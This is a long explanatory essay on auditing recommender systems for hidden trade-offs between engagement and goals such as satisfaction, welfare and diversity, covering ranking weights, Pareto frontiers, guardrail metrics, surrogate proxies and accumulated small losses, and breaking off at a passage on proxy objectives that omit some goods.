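# Auditing Recommender Systems for Hidden Trade-offs Between Engagement and Other Objectives

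## How a recommender system combines several goals in one ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger set. Such systems fill the feeds on Instagram and X, choose the next video on YouTube, build playlists on Spotify and suggest products in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system doesn't need a query, so the company that runs it has far more freedom over what appears. Most companies use that freedom to pursue more than one goal. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) sorts these competing goals into several kinds. Users want items that are relevant but also varied and new. Suppliers and the platform have their own interests, and the best hotel for a traveller may not be the one that earns the booking site the most. Short-term and long-term goals can also conflict, since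 what pleases a user tonight may not bring that user back next year.

A recommender system has to serve all these goals with one ordered list, and only one item can come first. When the goals conflict, the ranking determines how much of one the platform gives up for another, and users seldom learn how much. An audit is a systematic examination of a system against a stated question or standard, and an auditor of trade-offs tries to find out how much of each goal the platform gives up. Companies audit their own systems, academics and journalists test them from outside, and the Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits.

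### Gathering candidates

Scoring every item on every visit would take too long, so the first steps narrow the pool. Meta (2023) described how this works on Explore, the Instagram page where people discover new posts. Several retrieval methods pick candidates from billions of posts. Some find items similar to those the user has liked or saved, and others find posts that are popular locally. A fast, rough model then thins out the thousands that remain, and a slower, more precise model scores the best 100.

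The main Instagram feed starts from a smaller pool. According to Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows, removes those that break the rules, picks about 700 with a lightweight model and ranks about 500 by score. For the version of its system that X published in 2023, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports roughly 1,500 candidates per request, about half of them from accounts the user follows.

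These early cuts are easy to overlook, but a post dropped at this stage never gets a final score, regardless of the weights used later. The shortlist also favors some goals over others. Meta trains the fast Explore model to predict which items the slower one would rank near the top, so the later stage's priorities carry over into the earlier one.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each surviving candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Meta's list for the Instagram feed includes skipping the post, sending it to a friend in a direct message, turning on the sound and visiting the author's profile. For the top post only, Meta also predicts how likely the post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session.

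Most of these are forms of engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Companies care about such behaviour mainly as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as the set of ordinary behaviours on a platform that people think go along with value to the user, the company or someone else. But a user may click on a headline and then be disappointed by the article, so engagement does not always indicate value. According to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop with platform staff and researchers, clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks".

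Early recommender systems asked people more directly what they valued. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion forum Usenet in the mid-1990s, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke, and Netflix asked customers to rate films with stars. But as Partnership on AI recounts, it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to signals that took users no extra effort. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

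The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives two further reasons for ranking by engagement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The first is that users produce a lot of engagement data. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos of 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The second is that a system can measure engagement with each post within seconds. A company may also want advertising revenue, contented users and some civic benefit, but a system can't use these goals directly to choose the next post, because nobody can trace the effect of one post on a result that emerges over months.

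Ranking by engagement also benefits platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several of those platforms keep a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and these users spend substantially less time on the service and return less often than users of the ordinary feed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement, however, because the ordinary feed also depends on many other factors.

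Choosing how to measure engagement also means choosing which goal to favor. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and misleading thumbnails became common. When it began to count watch time as well, clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run.

### Adding the predictions into a score

The system now has a handful of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The usual method is a weighted sum:

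score = (like weight × like probability) + (reply weight × reply probability) + … and so on for every predicted action.

The ranking weights are the numbers that set how much each predicted action adds. In the set that X published in 2023, and has since changed, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Take two posts and only these two actions:

| | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
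| Post A | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 13.5 × 0.004 = 0.054 | 0.104 |
| Post B | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 13.5 × 0.008 = 0.108 | 0.128 |

The model predicts that Post A will get two and a half times as many likes as Post B, and more than twice as many reactions in total. Post B still ranks first because one reply counts for as much as 27 likes.

The probability in each product is a forecast that anyone with the data can check. If the model gives a post a reply probability of 0.004, about four in a thousand viewers should reply, and if forty do, the model is wrong. The weight of 13.5 can't be checked against reply counts in this way. Li and Gao make the same distinction, describing the prediction as forecasting and the weight as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

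Even if a company knew exactly which weights would best keep people using its service, choosing retention as the goal would still be a judgement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies do look for such weights, but experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data suffer from biases that are hard to remove. Workshop participants did agree that actions which take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be more strongly associated with retention than light ones, so a high weight on replies is not arbitrary.

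Meta says that tuning the weights in Explore lets its engineers "explore different tradeoffs between online engagement metrics". Some settings are easy to reject because they are worse than others for every goal. But along what economists call the Pareto frontier, no goal can gain unless another loses, so somebody has to choose which goals to favor.

### Surveys, penalties and diversity rules

Platforms rarely rank posts by predicted engagement alone. Explore lowers a post's score based on the predicted chance that the user will ask to see less of it. Many platforms also add quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop often found that such scores conflicted with predicted engagement, so a platform that gives them weight accepts less engagement, at least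 for a while.

Ratings have also returned, now as survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Thousands of people answer each day, but their answers cover only a tiny fraction of the videos watched, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answer for any viewer and video. The final scoring formula combines this prediction with predicted likes and watch time, moving videos up if their predicted rating is high and down if it is low.

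In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and engagement by 5.2 percent, which is good evidence that the older formula could have done better on both. Someone still has to decide how much a predicted survey answer should count relative to a predicted like. Meta calls the boost "modest" and gives no number.

The survey answer is a proxy, and the system uses only a prediction of that answer. Meta's model takes the main system's predictions of user behaviour as input. Viewers say that about 63 percent of the videos it marks as matching their interests do match them, compared with 48 percent for the rules of thumb it replaced. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether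 it is good for the world, so the choice of question partly determines the goal.

After scoring each item separately, the system assembles the feed. The highest-scoring items can make a poor feed when shown together. For example, a news ranker that used only scores might fill all ten top places with stories about Donald Trump. Explore therefore applies rules to the whole list, such as one against consecutive posts from the same author. At this stage, it also removes or lowers the rank of posts that other models flag as potentially harmful. These steps can move the post with the second-highest score to fifth place or remove it from the feed.

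The size of a penalty is a poor guide to its effect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users who pass it on. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10 percent hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20 percent reduced its reach tenfold because the chain of shares died out early. The model is highly simplified and its exact figures aren't meaningful, but it gives a reason not to infer a platform's priorities directly from its settings.

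### Deciding which changes to launch

All of these settings change over time. Explore alone has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and teams propose new ones all the time. To decide whether to release a change to everyone, companies run an A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and others keep the existing one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change.

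Goals also affect which changes to the ranking a platform launches, and these need not be the goals in the score. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of goals: the predictions inside the ranking formula, the metrics that decide a launch after a test of one or two weeks, the metrics by which a team judges six to twelve months of its work against users who did not get the changes, and company-wide targets such as daily users and revenue. Saying that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to any of these levels. A platform could leave advertising revenue out of its formula and still end up with a feed that favours revenue, by launching the changes that raised it and dropping the others.

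When a team judges a ranking change by watch time, the length of the test can determine whether the team keeps it. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once ranked videos it considered trashy lower. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but by three months they were watching more than users without the change.

Most tests track several metrics, which often give conflicting results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), from Spotify, sets out a formal rule for such cases. A success metric is one the team wants to raise, and a guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a set tolerance. In the paper's example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts.

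If the tolerance is 1 percent, the data must rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, a fall in podcast listening of 1 percent or more. A true fall of 0.3 percent can therefore pass. Spotify also tests for any decline in the same metric, but a loss that small may be too small for the experiment to detect. Like a ranking weight, the tolerance is a value judgement, in this case about how much podcast listening the company will risk for the sake of music. Some companies make these decisions without a formula. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at large platforms, describe teams negotiating when a change improves, say, the diversity of news but reduces engagement somewhat.

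Software now does much of the work of finding settings that balance several goals. For Explore, Meta's engineers can specify which settings to adjust, which metric to raise and how far certain others may fall, then leave an optimisation program to find the values. *AgentX* (2026) describes more extensive automation at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, where a group of AI agents proposes changes to the recommender system, writes the code, runs the A/B tests and learns from the results. Guardrail metrics can block a launch. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release, which together raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561 percent. People still review the work, but at that pace they can't consider each change at length. They therefore have to make more of the trade-offs before the agents start, when they choose the metric to raise and how far the others may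 fall.

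## What a trade-off is and when it is hidden

A trade-off is a choice between available options in which more of one good means less of another. If a system has room to improve on all its metrics, a company can raise one without lowering the others. Whether the company faces a trade-off therefore depends on what else it could have launched, which an auditor can't tell from a comparison with last month's ranking.

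### Inside the frontier and on it

One set of recommendations dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A set is Pareto-optimal if no other possible set dominates it. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) defines the Pareto frontier for recommender systems as the set of all scores that Pareto-optimal recommendations reach.

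If a ranking lies inside the frontier, at least one available change would raise one objective without lowering another, and some changes may raise both. No such change exists for a ranking on the frontier. So when two metrics rise together, the old ranking must have been inside the frontier. This doesn't establish whether the new ranking is on the frontier or, if it is, at which point.

Take a company that can keep its current ranking or launch one of two new ones:

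| | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 100 | 50 |
| Option A | 110 | 55 |
| Option B | 104 | 70 |

Both A and B dominate the current ranking, but neither dominates the other, so they make up the frontier if the company can build nothing else. Launching A raises engagement by 10 and satisfaction by 5, and the company can truthfully announce that people use the service more and like it better. Yet choosing A over B gives up 15 units of satisfaction for 6 of engagement, an exchange rate of 2.5 to 1. Once A is live, moving to B would lower engagement from 110 to 104, so a team responsible for engagement has a strong incentive to resist the change.

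The choice also limits how much weight the company can be giving to satisfaction. If it maximises engagement plus a weight *w* times satisfaction, option A scores 110 + 55*w* and option B scores 104 + 70*w*. A scores higher only if 15*w* is less than 6, so *w* must be below 0.4. At 0.4, both score 132.

Rejected options with higher engagement but lower satisfaction set a lower limit on the weight. If the company also rejected an option C with engagement of 112 and satisfaction of 45, then 110 + 55*w* must exceed 112 + 45*w*, so the weight must be above 0.2. With enough rejected options, an auditor could narrow the weight to a fairly small range.

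This inference holds only if the company knew about B and could have launched it, and if the scores are accurate, which short experiments don't guarantee. The limit also depends on the units. If satisfaction ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the limit would be 40 instead of 0.4, so a weight means little until someone converts it into terms people can judge, such as minutes of viewing per satisfied viewer.

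Instead of maximising a weighted sum, the company may use a guardrail and launch the option with the highest engagement among those with satisfaction of at least 50. It would then reject C and launch A. It would still launch A if B's satisfaction were 90, because satisfaction above the guardrail has no effect on the decision.

Researchers can calculate a frontier for a fixed set of test data, since they know which items each user liked. The operators of a live platform know only the options they have tried. Better engineering can also push the frontier outward.

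### How much the weights matter

The choice of point makes little difference on some frontiers. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) calls a trade-off tight when changing the weights hardly changes the outcome and loose when it changes the outcome a lot. Whether a ranking's trade-off is tight or loose depends on how closely the two predictions correlate across items. If the posts people click on are nearly always the ones they are glad to have seen, ranking by clicks produces much the same feed as ranking by satisfaction.

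Cunningham works this out for a system that shows a fixed number of items, with accurate predictions that follow a normal distribution. The frontier is then part of an ellipse. Scale the two predictions to the same spread and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. A ranking by engagement plus *w* times satisfaction then achieves:

engagement = (1 + *ρw*) / √(1 + 2*ρw* + *w*²)

satisfaction = (*ρ* + *w*) / √(1 + 2*ρw* + *w*²)

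Each result is a share of the largest improvement over a random selection that any ranking could achieve on that objective. Putting in a high and a low correlation gives:

| Weight on satisfaction | Engagement, *ρ* = 0.9 | Satisfaction, *ρ* = 0.9 | Engagement, *ρ* = 0.2 | Satisfaction, *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 93% | 98% | 38% |
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 77% | 77% |

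A company that ignores satisfaction altogether still gets 90 percent of the maximum possible if the correlation is 0.9, but only 20 percent if it is 0.2. In the second case, giving satisfaction a weight of only 0.2 nearly doubles it and reduces engagement by less than 2 percent. This is because the ellipse is almost flat near the point of maximum engagement, so the first gains in satisfaction require giving up little engagement and later ones require more. Real predictions may not follow a normal distribution, but the other distributions that Cunningham simulated gave roughly egg-shaped frontiers, which have the same property.

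Cunningham also expects trade-offs to be looser for decisions made higher up in a company. Choosing items for a feed leaves the least room, choosing which experiments to launch leaves more, choosing projects leaves more still, and deciding how many people work on each product leaves the most. A company that changed its main goal would then act on it chiefly by moving staff between teams. Cunningham supports this last step with diagrams, not a formal derivation. If it is right, an auditor who varied only the ranking weights could find a tight trade-off and miss a much looser one in staffing decisions.

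### Who gains and who loses

"Engagement" and "satisfaction" are averages over many people, and a trade-off may help some people while harming others. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe conflicts between users and other parties, such as travellers and hotel owners on a booking site. Owners want travellers to see their property and may stop listing it if it gets too little exposure. The site may therefore have to show some travellers a slightly worse match to keep its range of hotels. A trade-off may also affect people who don't use the system. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that suggests children's books to teachers, whose choices affect the children and their parents.

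Some platform goals conflict with users' interests more than others. *Mostra* (2022) examined a random sample of 100 million music listening sessions. Satisfaction was lower in sessions with a larger share of tracks meant to help listeners discover something new. Tracks from emerging artists and tracks the platform wanted to boost showed no correlation with satisfaction. These correlations come from past sessions, so they don't establish what would happen if the service added many more promoted tracks.

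Other conflicts are between the same user's short-term and long-term interests. Jannach and Abdollahpouri note that playing songs by artists a listener already knows is a safe way to avoid skips, but the listener may find nothing new for months and cancel. The company can also be the one that loses later, as when recommending discounted rooms brings in bookings today at the expense of profit.

Individual and aggregate goals can also conflict. Some designers recommend items about as popular as those each user chose before. In one study that Jannach and Abdollahpouri cite, this clearly changed some users' lists but reduced the system's overall bias towards popular items less than the researchers had expected. Conversely, designers who watch only overall metrics can miss effects on individual users. According to *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), designers typically add unfamiliar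 content until overall metrics decline. By then, users with little appetite for novelty may be well past their own limit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers much better off than a common bestseller list, but some gained far more than others.

Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024) combine several of these conflicts in a small example in *Recommender Ecosystems*. Five users prefer one creator, three prefer another, and a creator with fewer than four users leaves. If the system sends everyone to their favourite, the second creator leaves after one round, and the three users who preferred it are left with the first. If the system instead sends the second creator one of the five users who has only a slight preference for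 the first, both creators stay. That user is slightly worse off and the first creator loses one user, but the three others keep the creator they prefer, which benefits them much more than the switch hurts the one who moved.

The example leaves out nearly everything about real platforms, including competitors and changing tastes, but it shows that a system can give every user the best available recommendation today and still leave users as a group worse off later. The alternative arrangement is better only if one accepts the goal of maximising users' total benefit.

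### When the conflict is small

Objectives don't always conflict. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) mentions playlists that became more musically coherent and, in some cases, better at predicting what people would play. Survey ratings and engagement also rose together in the Facebook Reels test. In a nine-week trial that Jannach and Abdollahpouri report, customers received newsletters with recommendations from an algorithm that either considered or ignored profit. The profit-aware version earned the company more without reducing customers' trust, at least during those nine weeks.

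The most detailed case for small trade-offs comes from hotel search. A public dataset from the travel site Expedia covers 166,039 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, and Expedia listed the hotels in random order in about 30 percent of them. The random order makes it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position on its bookings from the effect of its quality. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2021, revised March 2026), Greminger used the random lists to estimate how much each hotel gains from moving up one place. Cheaper hotels gained more than expensive ones, and hotels that people tended to book anyway gained more than unattractive ones.

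For a site that earns a percentage of each sale, this creates two opposing effects. Putting expensive hotels first raises the average price of a booking, but it also reduces the number of bookings. To weigh one against the other, Greminger built a model in which customers scroll down the list, open the pages of promising hotels and then book one or leave. After fitting the model to 11,467 searches, Greminger simulated different rankings and compared each with random order:

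| Change from random order | Expedia's own ranking | Welfare-oriented ranking | Revenue-oriented ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.40% | +5.88% | +10.54% |
| Number of bookings | +1.83% | +12.09% | +9.78% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | −5.54% | +0.70% |
| Welfare per customer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Welfare here is the estimated dollar value of the outcome to the customer, minus the cost of searching. On these figures, Expedia's own ranking was well inside the frontier, because either alternative would have been better for both the site and its customers. Greminger concludes that the choice of objective matters less than earlier work suggested.

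The two alternatives still involve a trade-off, as options A and B do. The revenue-oriented ranking earns 4.4 percent more than the welfare-oriented one, but the average gain to customers who book is $2.90 smaller. A site that replaced Expedia's ranking with the revenue-oriented one could truthfully announce that everybody had gained, but readers of the announcement would not learn that customers who book would have gained more under the welfare-oriented ranking.

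These results come from a simulation, and its assumptions favour tidy results. The site earns only commission, with no paid placements, and the site knows customers' preferences and search habits as the model estimates them. Customers differ only through random variation in taste. They also learn how the new ranking works and adjust their expectations, although the trade-offs look similar if they don't. Both new rankings approximate the best possible ones.

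Others have found larger conflicts in the same data. Ursu, in *The Power of Rankings* (2018), reports that ranking by estimated utility benefits both consumers and the site, but Greminger points out that revenue fell in three of the four destinations Ursu studied. Compiani and colleagues, in *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (2024), likewise found that Expedia could have done better for both consumers and itself, but in their model a ranking that maximises revenue substantially lowers consumer welfare. Both studies assume that customers see the whole list at once and that inspecting hotels further down takes more effort. Greminger shows that a model of this type underestimates how steeply bookings fall with position, which is the effect that aligns the interests of site and customer. However, that type of model fits clicks better than Greminger's own. Even with a randomised experiment,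 then, the estimated size of the trade-off depends on what one assumes about how people search.

Showing several items at once can reduce the conflict between engagement and utility in another way. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar model this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). In their model, most users prefer popular items, and a minority would get more from niche ones. At first the platform doesn't know which group a user belongs to. On each visit it shows two items, and the user picks the better one or leaves. Engagement depends on whether the user picks anything, and utility depends on how much the user values the pick.

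The policy that maximises engagement shows only popular items, since many people with niche tastes will settle for one. An alternative policy starts by showing one popular item and one niche item. Most users can still take the popular item, so few leave, and anyone who picks the niche item reveals a taste that the platform can serve on later visits. This policy loses a minuscule amount of engagement but delivers substantially more utility, close to the maximum possible in the model.

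The model is deliberately simple, with two types of content and two items on the screen. An app that plays one video at a time couldn't hedge in this way, because showing a niche video would mean not showing a popular one. The conflict is small when measured in engagement, but a platform that refused to give up that small amount of engagement would deny users a substantial gain in utility.

### When a trade-off is hidden

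Some platforms admit to a conflict between objectives. Spotify states that "commercial considerations, such as the cost of content" may influence what it recommends. Burke and colleagues found the statement at the bottom of a page about recommendations and call such openness rare in the industry. A listener who reads it knows that Spotify sometimes weighs its own costs against the listener's taste, but can't judge how much enjoyment the listener loses as a result.

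A trade-off is hidden when the disclosed goals and metrics do not reveal it, whether or not the designers know about it. This definition requires no bad intent and, unlike most definitions of manipulation, no attempt to bypass users' judgement.

Sometimes the company knows about the trade-off. It has tested both A and B, launches A, and tells the public only that satisfaction has gone up. The hotel comparison site Trivago came close to this. It promised to help people find the cheapest rate for a hotel, and it highlighted one offer for each. But its algorithm gave significant weight to the fee that each booking site paid per click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* reports that Trivago's own data showed it had highlighted a higher-priced offer over a cheaper one in 66.8 percent of listings. Trivago admitted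 that between December 2016 and September 2019 it received about A$58 million for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and that customers overpaid by about A$38 million as a result. A court found that Trivago had misled consumers. If the site had told people plainly that fees helped to decide the top offer, the ranking would have cost them just as much, but the conflict would have been disclosed.

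In other cases nobody at the company has measured what it gives up. It may launch A after checking only engagement, or check satisfaction too but never build B. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much its recommender system adds to viewing compared with simpler ones. The study makes no precise claim about how this affects viewers' welfare, because people could be watching more for different reasons, not all of which would mean they are better off. It gives no evidence that Netflix has sacrificed welfare, but a company that chose its rankings on such estimates alone wouldn't know whether it had. The company could find out by ordinary means, such as asking viewers in an experiment.

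Trade-offs are hardest to find when nobody could detect them with the metrics in use. In the model by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, a platform that shows only popular items cannot use its logs to distinguish users who would love niche items from everyone else, because they all pick popular ones. The niche items get no clicks because the platform never shows them. Analyzing the same logs more carefully would not help, so the platform would have to show different items or measure something else.

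The example by Boutilier and colleagues has the same difficulty. After the second creator leaves, the system sends all eight users to the best creator it still has. Checking its recommendations against the remaining catalogue would reveal no fault, because the catalogue no longer includes the work that three of the users would have preferred.

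## How rising metrics can conceal a loss

In the hotel simulation, customers would have gained under either new ranking. But metrics can also rise while users end up worse off than before. This can happen in several ways, and a check that detects one will often miss another.

### A proxy that rises while the real good falls

Suppose a video app changes its ranking and the average satisfaction score in its survey rises by 0.5 points. Past data suggest that each point of satisfaction adds 0.3 points to well-being, so the team expects a gain of 0.15. But the new feed also keeps people up later, and the lost sleep lowers their well-being by 0.25 points, for a net loss of 0.10. The survey result is correct, so a larger sample would make the team more certain that satisfaction rose but would not reveal the loss.

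A metric can rise while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a proxy that researchers measure because the outcome they care about is slow or hard to observe. In the paradox, as defined in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), a treatment raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate raises the outcome on average, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. This can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

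*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate could mislead. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as lost sleep bypasses the satisfaction score? Could some other factor explain why the surrogate and outcome are correlated? And could the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the outcome depends on the surrogate in another?

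*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how both of the last two problems can arise in subscription streaming. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so a service that compares heavy viewers with light ones will overestimate how much extra viewing helps retention. In a more extreme case, a change strongly increases viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. If 800 loyal subscribers watch 30 minutes more a week and 200 wavering ones watch 10 minutes less, average viewing rises by 22 minutes. But if the decline leads one in twenty of the wavering subscribers to leave, the service loses ten customers.

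A company with a large archive of experiments can check its proxy by comparing, for each past test, the change in early viewing with the change in retention some months later. Random assignment balances free time between the groups only on average, and a group that happens to have more of it will show both more viewing and better retention. Because most tests barely move any metric, such chance differences make up much of the measured change. Adding more tests of the same size doesn't remove this bias. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each group at random and measure viewing in one part and retention in the other, so that the same chance difference can't affect both.

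Short-term data can be a good guide to later results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts based on the first 14 days of Netflix experiments with the effects measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time, but the forecasts missed at least a fifth of the changes that were worth launching according to the day-63 results.

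However, each forecast predicted a metric from its own early values, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". The Netflix result is good evidence that two weeks of data are often enough to predict a metric two months out, but it isn't evidence that the metric tracks what viewers value. Similarly, a company can check a proxy for retention against old experiments because it records retention anyway, but it can't do the same for sleep if nobody has measured it. To detect the loss in the video app, the company would have to ask a random sample of users in both groups about their sleep or well-being. For slow effects, it would also need a long-term holdout, a random group that doesn't receive the changes for months.

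### Averages that hide a minority

Even a direct measure of well-being can mislead if the company looks only at the average. Suppose a new ranking raises well-being by 0.2 points for 90 percent of users and lowers it by 0.9 points for the other 10 percent. The mean rises by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. On a service with 50 million users, five million are worse off, and each of them loses 4.5 times what each of the other users gains. Reporting the share of users who benefit would make the change look even better.

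An A/B test can't identify which users are worse off under the new ranking, because each user gets only one of the two rankings and nobody observes how that user would have fared with the other. A breakdown by age will reveal the harm if most of those users are teenagers. But they may instead share a trait the company doesn't record, such as insomnia. If they are spread evenly across ages and countries, every age group and country will show the same gain of 0.09.

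A company could also check the spread of the answers. If well-being normally has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the effects are unrelated to people's initial well-being, the new ranking would raise the standard deviation to about 2.03. The company would need tens of thousands of survey answers from each group to detect that increase, and it still wouldn't know whom the change had harmed.

Ruling out the surrogate paradox for the average user does not rule it out for every individual. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still harms some people. Later work cited in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) derives limits on the share of people who could be harmed this way. An auditor could use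 such limits to judge how widespread the hidden harm might be, even if they can't tell from the data who is harmed.

Average engagement can also hide a minority's preferences because it counts a choice the same whether the user is lukewarm or delighted. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* models popular and niche items, with a popular item worth 1 to everyone. If 1 percent of users love niche items, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero.

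When few users love niche items, starting with one popular and one niche item instead of two popular ones raises average utility but lowers engagement. If the platform values future visits almost as much as the present one, utility rises by 53 percent and engagement falls by 0.12 percent. If only the present visit counts, utility rises by 29 percent and engagement falls by 10.6 percent. A team that judged this policy by engagement in a short test would mainly see the early drop in engagement and would probably reject the policy.

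### Small losses that add up

A guardrail limits how much a single change may lower a metric, but small losses from many changes can still add up. If each of 20 launches lowers podcast listening by 0.3 percent, listening falls by about 5.8 percent in total (1 − 0.997²⁰), even though every launch could have passed a guardrail with a tolerance of 1 percent. The Spotify rule that Schultzberg and colleagues set out limits the risk of a wrong decision about one change and does not cover the combined loss. Kuaishou's AI agents produced ten releasable changes in three weeks, and at that rate would produce 20 in six weeks.

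The losses go unnoticed because the baseline moves. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated system for recommender research in which every accepted change becomes part of the baseline for later experiments. Accepting a harmful change by mistake therefore also lowers the standard for the next one. If the errors were random, gains and losses on the guardrail metric would partly cancel. Losses accumulate when most launches worsen that metric, as they might if music and podcasts compete for the same listening time.

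Some launches aren't tested against a set tolerance. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), discusses "neutral" launches, such as software upgrades and cost savings, which aren't supposed to move any metric. Most experimentation platforms approve such a launch if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. Noisy data widens the interval, which makes a harmful launch more likely to pass. A test against a tolerance would avoid this problem, but it often needs more users than teams can get, so they use the weaker rule.

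The paper proposes using the expected loss instead, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. With an estimated effect *m* and a standard error *s*, the formula is:

expected loss = *s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Two tests with the same estimate show the difference between the rules:

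| | Noisy test | Precise test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Standard error | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.28% to +0.68% | −0.50% to −0.10% |
| Decision under the interval rule | Launch | Block |
| Expected loss | 0.38% | 0.30% |

The interval rule approves the launch that the company knows less about, even though that launch has the higher expected loss. On 17 past experiments, blocking any launch with an expected loss above 1 percent reproduced every decision of an expert committee. This is a weak test because the committee had rejected only three launches.

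A limit on expected loss still applies to one launch at a time. Alcain and colleagues also warn that teams may rework a change and retest it until it passes by luck. To counter this "cumulative metric erosion", they suggest pulling noisy estimates towards the typical result of past launches.

Guardrails also differ in what happens when a metric falls. In *AgentX*, Kuaishou's system blocks a launch only if the decline is severe. It refers moderate declines to a person, and it only monitors some other metrics. This sensibly avoids discarding good changes, but a metric that is only monitored could fall at every launch without stopping any of them.

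To find the accumulated loss, an auditor needs either a comparison with a fixed older version or a complete record of how each launch affected each guardrail. Companies may not have such a record. *AutoLR* reports that structured guardrail data are recoverable for only part of the archive for one- and two-column feeds, and that the full-screen video feed has no equivalent data.

### Goods missing from the objective

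A guardrail covers only goods that somebody thought to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens to the goods that nobody included. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. A designer gives the system a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

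Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process could not have settled.

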